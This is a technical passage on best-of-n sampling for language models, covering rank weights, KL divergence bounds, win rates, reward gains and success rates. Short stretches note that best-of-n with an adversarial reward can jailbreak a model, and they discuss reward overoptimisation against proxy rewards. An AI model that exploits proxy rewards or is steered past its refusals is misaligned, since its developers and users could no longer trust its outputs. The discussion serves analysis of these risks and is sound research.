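A strictly increasing transformation of the reward keeps the order of the scores, so it leaves F, F⁻ and the best-of-n policy unchanged. The transformation can differ between prompts, since best-of-n only compares candidates for the same prompt. For example, a reward model that gives higher scores to every answer to an easy question defines the same best-of-n policy as one that corrects for difficulty.

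The word "strictly" matters because rounding or capping scores can create ties. Suppose a cap gives the fair and excellent completions the same score. They then form a group with F = 1 and F⁻ = 0.3, and their weight under best-of-2 is (1 − 0.09)/0.7 = 1.3. The fair completion's probability rises to 0.78 instead of 0.72, and the excellent one's to 0.13 instead of 0.19. As n grows, the excellent completion's probability approaches 1/7, its original share of the tied group, whereas it would approach 1 without the cap.

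Gui and colleagues describe a family of policies that includes best-of-n. Each multiplies the reference density by a function of the reward that never decreases and may vary between prompts. Another member is the exponential tilt, the target distribution of KL-regularised training. Its weights depend on the distances between scores, so results about the tilt don't automatically apply to best-of-n. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study exponential tilts of the raw score. They calculate the KL divergence that best-of-n produces before applying their predictions to it.

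### Repeated selection and fractional n

The density formula gives a simple proof that selecting the best of n samples from a best-of-m policy is the same as best-of-mn. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) states that best-of-n raises the cumulative distribution of the reward to the power n, so a draw from π^(m) scores no higher than y with probability F(y)^m. If π^(m) is then used as the reference model for best-of-n, the reward rank of y starts at F(y)^m and is raised to (F(y)^m)ⁿ = F(y)^(mn). The same holds for F⁻.

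We can check this with the example. Best-of-2 gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.72 and 0.19, so the new reward ranks are 0.09, 0.81 and 1. Squaring them gives 0.0081, 0.6561 and 1, and the differences between successive values are the best-of-4 probabilities, 0.0081, 0.648 and 0.3439. Both rounds must use the same reward function, because a second reward would put the completions in a different order.

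Running both rounds by sampling still takes four draws from the original model, as many as best-of-4. Training in stages, as Sessa and colleagues do, can avoid this. If each model perfectly imitated best-of-2 sampling from the previous one, ten steps would give best-of-1,024 while drawing only two samples at a time. In practice, the imitation is imperfect, and errors carry over from one step to the next.

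The formula also works when n isn't a whole number. For any real τ ≥ 1, F^τ − (F⁻)^τ is never negative and sums to 1 over all completions, so it defines a policy π^(τ). In the continuous limit, its rank weight is τ·F^(τ−1), which never exceeds τ. With τ = 2.5, the three completions have probabilities of about 0.049, 0.719 and 0.232.

When τ is not a whole number, π^(τ) can't be sampled by drawing τ completions and keeping the best, and Beirami and colleagues remark that it isn't immediately clear how to sample from such a policy. For τ = 2.5, tossing a coin to decide between best-of-2 and best-of-3 doesn't work, because it gives probabilities of about 0.059, 0.711 and 0.231, which differ from those of π^(2.5). The winner's rank is easy to generate, since a uniform random number raised to the power 1/τ has the right distribution, but finding a text with that rank is hard. Fractional values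 are still useful in training, where a developer can aim for π^(τ) without sampling from it directly, and in proofs that treat n as a continuous quantity.

### Estimating rank weights from comparisons

The rank weight depends only on F and F⁻, so one can estimate it without knowing any text's probability. The share of fresh completions for the same prompt that score no higher than y estimates F, and the share that score strictly lower estimates F⁻. The reward function need not produce numbers, as long as it ranks any two texts consistently.

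The weights also make it possible to estimate averages under the best-of-n policy from ordinary samples. For any quantity q(y), such as length or correctness, the average of q(y) under π^(n) equals the average under π_ref of q(y) times the rank weight. Suppose the fair completion in the example has 100 words and the other two have 50 each. The average length under best-of-2 is 0.3 × 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 1.2 × 100 + 0.1 × 1.9 × 50 = 86 words, compared with 80 under π_ref. Schweisthal and colleagues use the same identity to estimate the policy's average true reward from logged responses.

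The obvious way to estimate the weight is to put the observed proportion into the formula. Sessa and colleagues estimated reward ranks during training from 16 samples per prompt and found the method very effective. They mostly used small values of n, and they warn that errors in the estimated rank matter more as n grows. This is because the formula raises the estimate to the power n − 1. Suppose a completion has a true rank of 0.95 and ties are negligibly likely. With n = 8, its weight is 5.6, and estimates from 16 samples average 5.9. With n = 64, its weight is 2.5, but the estimates average about 29. In 44% of cases, all 16 samples score lower than the completion, so its estimated rank is 1 and its estimated weight is 64.

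Schweisthal and colleagues avoid this bias by counting groups of samples. When there are no ties, the weight is n times the probability that n − 1 fresh draws all score lower than y. They estimate this probability as the share of groups of n − 1 samples from the pool in which every sample scores lower than y. If 8 of 10 samples score lower than y and n = 3, then 28 of the 45 pairs qualify, and the estimated weight is 3 × 28/45 ≈ 1.87. Using the proportion 0.8 directly would give 3 × 0.8² = 1.92. If some members of a group tie with y, the group counts as a fraction equal to y's chance of winning the tie-break.

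This estimate is correct on average for any pool of at least n − 1 samples, but it can be very noisy when the pool is small. With 63 samples and n = 64, there is only one group, so the estimated weight of the rank-0.95 completion is 64 about 4% of the time and 0 otherwise. A larger pool has many more groups, so its estimate is steadier. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 responses per prompt in their tests on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and studied values of n up to 256.

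The estimated rank needs a small correction when the completion being ranked is part of the pool. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* ranks each response within a pool of 960 and divides its position by 961. Dividing by 960 would give the top response an estimated rank of exactly 1, as if the model could never write anything better. When there are no ties, the best of 960 responses has an average reward rank of 960/961, so about one fresh draw in 961 would beat it. The method gives tied responses the average of their positions, which is roughly midway between F⁻ and F. This is a sensible summary of where a response ranks, but computing a rank weight with ties requires F⁻ and F separately.

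## How far the policy moves from the reference model

The rank weight is the factor by which best-of-n changes one completion's probability. The KL divergence of π^(n) from π_ref measures how far the whole policy has moved. It is the average logarithm of the rank weight over the completions that best-of-n returns. In the continuous limit, where every completion is rare and no two have the same score, the divergence depends only on n.

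### Deriving the formula

In this limit, a winner with reward rank u has weight n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ between 0 and 1. The KL divergence is therefore

D_KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log u du

The function uⁿ·log u − uⁿ/n has derivative n·uⁿ⁻¹·log u. It goes from 0 at u = 0 to −1/n at u = 1, so the last integral is −1/n and

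D_KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n

If every winner had the maximum weight of n, the divergence would be log n. The subtracted term, which is always less than 1, appears because most winners rank slightly below the top.

The formula gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about 0.69 nats, so the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the divergence. It would take about 120 draws per prompt to reach the 3.8 nats of the summarisation policy that Stiennon and colleagues trained with β = 0.10, and about 485 million to reach the 19 nats of their β = 0.05 policy.

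Researchers often compare alignment methods by plotting reward against KL divergence, and the formula lets them place best-of-n on such a plot without computing the probability of any text. Beirami and colleagues list six papers that treated it as an equality, beginning with the summarisation paper by Stiennon and colleagues. Another was OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, whose derivation relied on the continuous limit without stating it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also used the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studied how optimising a proxy reward affects the score from a fixed "gold" reward model that stands in for human judges.

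### Why it is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues proved that the true divergence is never larger than log n − (n − 1)/n, and showed that it can be much smaller. Their simplest example is the fifty-fifty toy model, which amounts to tossing a coin. Best-of-n returns the bad completion with probability 1/2ⁿ, so

D_KL(π^(n) ‖ π_ref) = log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(p) = −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p)

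Since h is never negative, the divergence can't exceed log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The last column of the table shows the example where poor, fair and excellent completions have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1.

| n | Formula | Coin, exact | Three completions, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 | 1.491 |
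| 64 | 3.175 | 0.693 | 2.291 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.693 | 2.303 |

The earlier picture of a line explains the gap. Each completion covers a stretch of the line, and the rightmost of n random points determines which completion is selected. The integral above measures how unevenly that rightmost point is distributed along the whole line, including within each completion's stretch. The true divergence excludes the unevenness within a stretch, because moving the point there doesn't change the text.

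The proof by Beirami and colleagues gives the exact gap between the formula and the true KL divergence. For each completion, they take the distribution of the rightmost point, given that it lands on that completion's stretch, and compute its KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the stretch. The gap is the average of these divergences, weighted by each completion's probability of winning. KL divergences are never negative, so the gap isn't either. For the coin with n = 2, the gap is 0.062 nats, with 0.048 from the bad completion's half of the line and 0.014 from the good completion's half.

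### When the formula is accurate

Short stretches leave little room for unevenness, so the formula works well when every completion is rare. Beirami and colleagues prove that

gap ≤ 2n(n − 1) · Σ π_ref(y|x)², summed over all completions y

The sum is the probability that two independent draws are the same text. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the gap is at most four times the expected number of identical pairs among the candidates. If the most probable completion has probability δ, the sum is at most δ, so the formula is accurate whenever n²δ is much smaller than 1. If δ is one in a million and n = 64, the gap is at most 0.008 nats.

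This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. At n = 1,000 with the same δ, the limit on the error rises to 2 nats. But if the model has a million equally likely completions, the actual error is far below a thousandth of a nat.

The formula log n − (n − 1)/n usually gives an accurate estimate of the KL divergence for long, open-ended responses, but not for short or near-certain answers. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with the highest-scoring text 90% of the time. Best-of-n sampling can't multiply any response's probability by more than 1/0.9, so the divergence is at most log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats for any n. The formula gives 2.05 nats for n = 20. In general, if the highest-scoring completion has probability ε under the reference model, the divergence approaches log(1/ε) as n grows and never exceeds it.

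Tied rewards cause the same problem even when every text is rare. All completions in a tied group have the same rank weight, so the group affects the divergence as a single text with the same total probability would. For example, if a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts under the pass-or-fail reward from the previous section, best-of-64 raises its success rate to 47%. The divergence is then 1.50 nats, not the 3.17 that the formula gives. When the reward has ties, the condition for accuracy must therefore use the probability of the largest tied group, and the expected number of tied pairs replaces the number of identical pairs.

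The true divergence can also rise in steps. Beirami and colleagues consider a model with five possible completions, where the best one has probability 1/10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence levels off near log 4 ≈ 1.39 nats once n is large enough that the samples reliably include the best of the four common completions. It starts to rise again as n approaches 10,000 and the rare completion begins to appear. At n = 100, the true value is 1.41 nats, while the formula gives 3.62.

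### Estimating the divergence

To get a better figure for a particular prompt, Beirami and colleagues first calculate the contribution of the highest-scoring completion exactly and treat everything below it as continuous. If that completion has probability ε, this gives

d_n(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [log n + (n − 1)·log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) · log[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ)/ε]

d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the true divergence. It depends on the probability of the model's best possible completion, which is usually unknown because n draws may not include that completion. The estimator instead uses the reference probability of the text that best-of-n returns, and averages the result over several runs. Each estimate lies between zero and the value given by the original formula. The conjecture that the average is never below the true divergence is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly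 generated numerical tests.

In the coin example, each outcome has probability 1/2, so the estimator gives the same number on every run. For n = 4 it gives 0.499, while the true value is 0.459 and the formula gives 0.636. By n = 16 the estimate matches the true value to three decimal places. In the example with five completions and n = 100, a single estimate is usually about 1.39, but about one run in a hundred includes the rare completion and gives 3.62. The average estimate is 1.41, which matches the true value to two decimal places. Someone who made only a few runs would probably not see the higher estimate.

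Beirami and colleagues also tried the estimator on Gemma 2 9B, an instruction-tuned language model from Google, at temperature 1. They chose four prompts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions:

- turn "It is going to rain tomorrow" into a yes-or-no question
- describe the function of a computer motherboard
- name the capital of France
- give three tips for staying healthy

One test used the log-probability of the response under the model as the reward, and another used brevity. For the two prompts with more predictable answers, the formula was already too high at n ≈ 20. But the estimator stayed close to d_n(ε), with ε bounded using 100 samples.

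This evidence is limited because Beirami and colleagues describe the prompts as cherry-picked and used a tighter upper bound as their benchmark here. Both rewards also tend to be higher for short or common answers, for which the formula is least accurate. A learned reward model that gives higher scores to detailed answers would select rare texts more often, so the correction would be smaller.

The estimator needs the reference probability of the returned text, which some commercial interfaces don't provide. It also assumes that no two completions have the same score. The earlier judge gives its top score to 10% of a model's outputs, each of them rare. If all the other outputs have distinct scores and n = 64, the estimator returns about 3.17 nats, while the true divergence is 2.29. Setting ε to the total probability of the winner and all outputs tied with it removes this error.

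### A proof that covers ties

Youssef Mroueh uses the data processing inequality to give another proof of the bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. The inequality is that applying the same operation to two random quantities can't increase the KL divergence between them. Intuitively, the operation can't add information that distinguishes them.

The proof starts with n independent random numbers E₁, …, E_n from the exponential distribution, for which P(E ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−t). It then proceeds as follows:

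1. An increasing function T turns an exponential number into a reward with the same distribution as the reward of one reference draw. It computes 1 − e^(−E), which is uniform between 0 and 1, and returns the reward at that position in the reference model's ranking.
2. Because T is increasing, the highest of n rewards has the same distribution as T applied to the largest of the n exponential numbers.
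3. By the data processing inequality, the divergence between the best-of-n reward and the reward of a single draw is at most the divergence between the largest exponential number and a single one.
4. A second application of the inequality extends this from rewards to texts. It requires that, once the reward is known, both policies choose among the texts with that reward in the same way.
5. The largest exponential number has density n(1 − e^(−t))ⁿ⁻¹·e^(−t), and dividing by the density of a single one gives n(1 − e^(−t))ⁿ⁻¹. Substituting u = 1 − e^(−t) turns the KL divergence into the integral solved above, so it equals log n − (n − 1)/n.

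The condition in step 4 holds for best-of-n with any tie-break that ignores the text. Mroueh's proof therefore covers tied scores, which the proof by Beirami and colleagues excludes, and it doesn't require a finite number of possible completions.

The proof also shows that the bound is exact if every completion has a different reward and the cumulative distribution of the reward is continuous and strictly increasing, because no step then loses information. Text never meets these conditions exactly, because every text a language model can produce has a positive probability, which makes the cumulative distribution jump at that text's reward. For n ≥ 2, the true divergence is therefore always below the formula's value, although the difference may be far too small to measure. Models with continuous outputs, such as diffusion models for images, can in principle reach equality.

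### Other divergences

The same proof works for many other measures of how two distributions differ. An *f-divergence* is the average of f(weight) over the reference model's outputs, where the weight is the ratio of the two probabilities and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For any such measure, Mroueh shows that the divergence between best-of-n and the reference model is at most ∫₀¹ f(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du. Three of his bounds are:

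- Chi-squared divergence, the average of (weight − 1)²: (n − 1)²/(2n − 1)
- Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of completions: n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1))
- Rényi divergence of order α: (1/(α − 1)) · log[nᵅ/(α(n − 1) + 1)]

Rényi divergence is a family of measures indexed by α rather than a single f-divergence, but it also obeys the data processing inequality. Higher values of α emphasize completions with large weights more. As α approaches 1, the bound becomes log n − (n − 1)/n, and as α goes to infinity it becomes log n, the logarithm of the largest possible weight.

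| n | KL | Rényi, α = 2 | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.11 | 7.26 | 0.78 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.47 | 31.3 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 6.22 | 499 | 0.99 |

Chi-squared divergence grows roughly in proportion to n, while KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. The chi-squared divergence matters when researchers reweight reference samples to estimate averages under best-of-n. If the weights are known, a standard rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size by dividing the number of samples by one plus the chi-squared divergence. For best-of-64, 512 reference samples are then worth about 16 draws from the policy. Splitting the same samples into eight groups and keeping the best of each would give only eight draws.

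### Blockwise and soft selection

Blockwise best-of-n selects a candidate for each block, so its divergence can be much larger than that of ordinary best-of-n. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most (log n − (n − 1)/n) times the average number of blocks. With four candidates per 16-token block and a 256-token response, the limit is 16 × 0.636 ≈ 10.2 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 70,000 draws to move that far. The blockwise procedure generates 1,024 tokens, the same number as four complete responses.

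*Soft best-of-n* moves less. It draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ · score), so a larger λ makes the selection stricter. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, show that if scores lie between 0 and R, its divergence is at most

log[n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−λR))]

With λR = 2 and n = 64, this bound is 1.90 nats, and it stays below 2 however many candidates the program draws. As λ goes to infinity, the policy becomes ordinary best-of-n and the bound becomes log n, which is up to one nat looser than the formula above.

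### What a small KL divergence guarantees

Beirami and colleagues write that a small KL divergence implies that a policy largely preserves the reference model's capabilities. They cite other studies for this claim and don't test it themselves. They also suggest that their bound could help compliance teams show that a deployed policy hasn't drifted too far from a safe reference model.

Best-of-n guarantees a limit on how much the frequency of any property of the responses can change, and this limit follows more directly from n than from the KL divergence. Suppose a fraction p of the reference model's responses to a prompt have some property, such as containing a factual error. Best-of-n can return such a response only if at least one draw has the property, and it must return one if all n draws do. The property's frequency in best-of-n outputs therefore lies between pⁿ and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For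 example, an error that occurs once in 10,000 responses can occur in at most 0.64% of best-of-64 outputs under any reward function. For n = 2, no property's frequency can change by more than 25 percentage points, which is the total variation bound in the table.

The KL divergence alone gives a weaker guarantee. Pinsker's inequality limits total variation to √(KL/2). At n = 4, the formula's KL value allows a change of 56 percentage points, compared with 47 in the table. From n = 20 onwards the limit exceeds 100 points, so it rules nothing out.

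Even the stronger guarantee does little to protect common behaviour when n is large. Suppose 99% of a model's answers to a medical question include advice to see a doctor, and the reward model always scores answers without this advice higher. Best-of-64 then includes the advice only 53% of the time. If the reward depends on nothing else, the divergence is 1.50 nats, the same as in the pass-or-fail example.

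KL divergence also doesn't distinguish between good and bad changes. OpenAI describes it as measuring "how much optimization we have done", and gives the example of drawing samples until one falls in a chosen subset, where the KL divergence is the negative logarithm of the subset's probability. By this measure, best-of-64 moves about as far as a policy that only returns outputs from a fixed 4% of the reference distribution, but the divergence doesn't identify which 4%. If there are no ties and every completion is rare, best-of-16 for politeness and best-of-16 for rudeness both have a divergence of 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues acknowledge that best-of-n with an adversarial reward can jailbreak a model, getting it to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

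Two policies can also have the same divergence from the reference model even if one changes only the style of its responses and the other changes their substance. Suppose the reference model opens 20% of its responses with a greeting, and a policy always does so but otherwise writes as before. Its divergence is log 5 ≈ 1.61 nats. Now suppose the reference model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time, and another policy complies 50% of the time. If nothing else changes, its divergence is 0.5·log(50) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.99), which is also about 1.61 nats. Most users would barely notice the extra greetings, but the increase in compliance would make the model unsafe to deploy.

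Removing a behaviour entirely can add very little KL divergence. If the reference model gives one kind of answer 5% of the time, a policy that never gives it but keeps all other answers in the same proportions has a divergence of only log(1/0.95) ≈ 0.05 nats. The divergence is small because it is averaged over the new policy's outputs, which don't include the removed answers. The *forward KL* is averaged over the reference model's outputs instead, and is infinite here. For best-of-n, Mroueh bounds the forward KL by n − 1 − log n. With n = 64, this is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 in the usual direction, because completions in the lower half of the ranking almost disappear.

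Two policies equally far from the reference model in KL divergence can differ in quality. Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between KL divergence and the gold reward has a different mathematical form for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. A KL value that is safe for one method may therefore be too high for the other.

Small divergences are even less informative when the errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In that case, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that a policy can score arbitrarily high on the proxy despite the KL penalty, yet have no more true utility than the reference model. Best-of-n can exploit such errors only to a limited extent at a fixed n, because the rank weight never exceeds n, so the average of any non-negative quantity can rise by a factor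 of at most n.

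## How much reward and win rate the policy gains

A policy can move far from the reference model without getting any better. This section considers the ideal case, in which the score used to select a completion also measures its true quality. Errors in the score can shrink or even reverse the gains from best-of-n. The two measures of these gains are win rate and average reward.

### The win rate

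Measuring the win rate means comparing the best of n reference draws with one more reference draw. That makes n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution. If no two of them have the same score, each is equally likely to be the best. The policy loses only if the extra draw is the best one, which has probability 1/(n + 1), so

win rate = n/(n + 1)

The win rate is 66.7% for n = 2, 80% for n = 4, 94.1% for n = 16 and 98.5% for n = 64. The second draw adds 16.7 percentage points, and the sixty-fourth adds about 0.02.

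The argument doesn't depend on the prompt, the model or the reward function, so the win rate is the same for all of them. The win rate therefore doesn't measure how large the improvement is. If a model's answers to a question are all nearly equally good, best-of-4 still wins 80% of the time, but by margins no reader would notice.

The formula also applies only when the judge and the selector use the same score. In WebGPT, where people were the judges, best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons instead of the 98.5% given by the formula.

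### Ties lower the win rate

If a tie counts as half a win, a completion's win rate against a fresh reference draw is F⁻ + (F − F⁻)/2 = (F + F⁻)/2. The poor, fair and excellent completions from the earlier example, which have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, have win rates of 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95.

Beirami and colleagues use the same definition but print 0.3, 0.75 and 0.95 for this example. Those values can't be right, because the reference model would then win 63.5% of the time against itself instead of 50%. The correct values, 0.15, 0.6 and 0.95, give 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.5.

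The policy's win rate is the average of (F + F⁻)/2 over its own outputs. Best-of-4 returns the three completions with probabilities 0.0081, 0.648 and 0.3439, so its win rate is

0.0081 × 0.15 + 0.648 × 0.6 + 0.3439 × 0.95 ≈ 0.717

For n = 4, the formula n/(n + 1) gives 0.8. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is always an upper bound on the win rate, and counting ties among the n + 1 draws shows why. If m of the draws share the top score, the extra draw is one of them with probability m/(n + 1). When m is at least 2, the policy ties if the extra draw is one of the m and wins if it is not. Counting a tie as half a win, its win rate is 1 − m/(2(n + 1)). For m = 2 this equals n/(n + 1), the same as with no tie, so only a tie between three or more draws at the top lowers the win rate.

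| n | n/(n + 1) | Coin, exact | Three completions, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.626 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.719 | 0.717 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.885 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.750 | 0.950 |

As n grows, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2, where ε is the probability that a reference draw gets the highest possible score. If a judge gives its top mark to 10% of a model's outputs, the win rate cannot exceed 95%, however large n is.

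If no two completions have the same reward, the true win rate differs from n/(n + 1) by at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two reference draws are the same text. This bound grows linearly with n, while the corresponding bound for the KL divergence grows with n². If no completion has a probability above one in a million, n/(n + 1) is off by at most 0.0005 at n = 1,000.

How a paper counts ties can affect the win rate more than the choice of n. Gui and colleagues count a tie as a full win. This makes no difference when rewards are continuous, as they assume in proving that the win rate is exactly n/(n + 1). In the three-completion example, however, their definition gives best-of-4 a win rate of 93% and the reference model a win rate of 73% against itself.

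### Average reward when scores are normal

Unlike the win rate, the gain in average reward depends on how much the model's completions vary in quality. If the rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average best-of-n reward exceeds the reference model's average by 0.56σ for n = 2, 1.03σ for n = 4 and 1.77σ for n = 16. The coefficients of σ are the expected maxima of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If all completions for a prompt score about the same, σ and the gain are both small.

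This suggests giving more draws to prompts with more variable answers. Suppose two prompts have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and share 20 draws. Giving each prompt ten draws produces a total gain of 6.16, while giving four to the first and sixteen to the second produces 6.33. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, propose dividing draws in this way after taking a small pilot sample for each prompt.

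*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* gives a general upper bound on the gain:

average best-of-n reward − average reference reward ≤ √(2σ²(log n − (n − 1)/n))

For n = 2, 4 and 16, the bound is 0.62σ, 1.13σ and 1.92σ, about a tenth more than the exact values for normally distributed rewards. The bound requires the rewards to be *sub-Gaussian*, which roughly means that their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Precisely, if r̄ is the average reward under the reference model, the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(r − r̄)) must be at most λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

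The proof works for any policy π:

1. Compare π with the distribution proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(λr(x, y)), for some positive λ. The KL divergence between them can't be negative. Writing it out and rearranging gives λ × gain ≤ D + log(average of exp(λ(r − r̄)) under π_ref), where D is the KL divergence of π from π_ref.
2. Because the rewards are sub-Gaussian, the last term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ gives gain ≤ D/λ + λσ²/2.
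3. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D). For best-of-n, D is at most log n − (n − 1)/n.

Since step 1 allows any policy, Mroueh concludes that no algorithm can exceed this limit at a given KL divergence. Only a reference model whose rewards have heavier tails could allow a larger gain.

### Bounded, normal and heavy-tailed rewards

For large n, the gain depends on the upper tail of the reward distribution. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use a classical theorem that if the distribution of the highest of n rewards, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable shape as n grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. Light-tailed rewards, such as normal ones, lead to a Gumbel distribution, heavy-tailed rewards to a Fréchet distribution, and many rewards with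 a fixed maximum to a Weibull distribution. The theorem describes a limit, but *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found in simulations with normal rewards that the Gumbel distribution already fit closely at n = 32.

The gain from best-of-n sampling depends on how the reward is distributed. The table gives the gain over a single draw for four standard distributions, in standard deviations of the reward. The Pareto distribution used here has a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t falls as 1/t³.

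| n | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Pareto | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.53 | 1.77 | 2.38 | 2.24 | 2.69 |
| 64 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 3.74 | 4.53 | 5.59 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.91 | 22.34 |

Uniform rewards have a ceiling, and the average distance from the best of n draws to that ceiling is proportional to 1/(n + 1), so after 16 draws there is little left to gain. With normal rewards, the average best reward keeps growing, but only like σ√(2 log n). Going from 4 draws to 16 adds 0.74 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.58. With exponential rewards, each doubling of n eventually adds about 0.69. With Pareto rewards, each doubling eventually multiplies the average best reward by 1.26.

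Heavy tails increase the gain only when n is large. At n = 2 the Pareto distribution gives the smallest gain in the table, because its standard deviation comes mostly from rare, very high rewards that usually don't appear in two draws.

The last column applies to any reward with a finite standard deviation. The gain is the average under the reference model of (rank weight − 1) × (reward − r̄), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this to σ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Substituting the earlier bound on that divergence gives a limit of σ(n − 1)/√(2n − 1). Uniform rewards reach this limit at n = 2.

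For rewards with somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution, such as exponential rewards, Mroueh adds a term to the bound that is proportional to the KL divergence. With exponential rewards and n = 1,000, this bound is 9.35 standard deviations, while the actual gain is 6.49.

Li and colleagues examined the upper tail of a real reward model's scores. They used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to generate the openings of answers to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. For 11 of these openings, they sampled completions and scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. The full score distributions were often skewed, but the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve. In the two cases they present in most detail, with 5,000 samples each, the normal fit to the tail had an R² of 0.996 and 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

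They use this regularity to predict results for large n from a small sample. The method fits a normal tail to the top tenth of the observed scores. Its prediction is the fitted mean plus the fitted standard deviation times the expected maximum of n standard normals. If the tail is normal, the error grows only like √(log n) and shrinks like 1/√m, where m is the number of scores observed. Eleven openings from one small model are weak evidence about other models or tasks. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that Kwa and colleagues also found light tails in two other reward models, based on Pythia-1.4B and Starling-7B.

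A normal tail can't continue forever in any case, because a model with a limited response length has a finite number of possible completions, and one of them has the highest score. The gain must eventually level off, though perhaps only at values of n too large to use in practice.

The tail also depends on the scale of the scores. Replacing each normally distributed score r with exp(r) makes the rewards heavy-tailed, so the gain from extra draws looks much bigger. But best-of-n still returns the same texts, with the same win rate. A claim about how quickly returns in average reward diminish therefore means little unless the reward is in meaningful units, such as money earned or minutes saved.

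### Success rates with a perfect checker

The units are clear when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, because the average reward is then the success rate. This is pass@n, so for a reference model that succeeds with probability p,

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The failure rate falls exponentially in n, but slowly when p is small. Reaching a 95% success rate takes about 3/p draws, or 299 for p = 1% and 2,995 for p = 0.1%.

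The win rate can be misleading here because of ties. If the base model's success rate is p and best-of-n's is q, the win rate of best-of-n is (1 + q − p)/2. When the base model is right 90% of the time, best-of-n can remove nearly every error and still have a win rate of only about 55%.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) lists a few areas where reliable checkers exist: software with a test suite, proofs that a proof assistant can verify, and numerical answers with a known key. A wrong program can still pass a finite set of tests. Most tasks have no such checker, so published results for repeated sampling often show what a perfect selector would achieve rather than how a deployed system performs.

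These results are usually averages over many problems, and the average rises more slowly with n than the formula would predict from the average success probability. Suppose a model's success probability is 19% on half the problems in a benchmark and 1% on the rest, for an average of 10%. With 16 draws, it solves 97% of the first half and 15% of the second, or 56% overall. If its success probability were 10% on every problem, it would solve 81%.

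In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), the share of hard geometry problems with at least one correct answer rose from 60.3% with 8 samples to 68.9% with 16. If every problem had been equally hard, doubling the number of samples would have squared the failure rate and raised the share to 84.3%. The difference suggests that many of the remaining problems had very low success probabilities. On easier problems, the language model Qwen2.5-7B got 51.8% right when it always chose the most probable token, and at least one of 16 samples was correct for 89.9%. The 51.8% figure isn't the n = 1 point on the same curve, because changing how the model picks tokens changes the reference model.

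*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses a Beta distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1, to model how the success probability p varies between problems. The average failure rate then falls roughly as n^(−α), where a smaller α means that more problems have a p near zero. For example, if p is uniform between 0 and 1, α is 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(n + 1). The failure rates in the geometry experiment, 39.7% and 31.1%, correspond to an α of about 0.35. If the same power law continued, 32 samples would cover about 76% of the problems.

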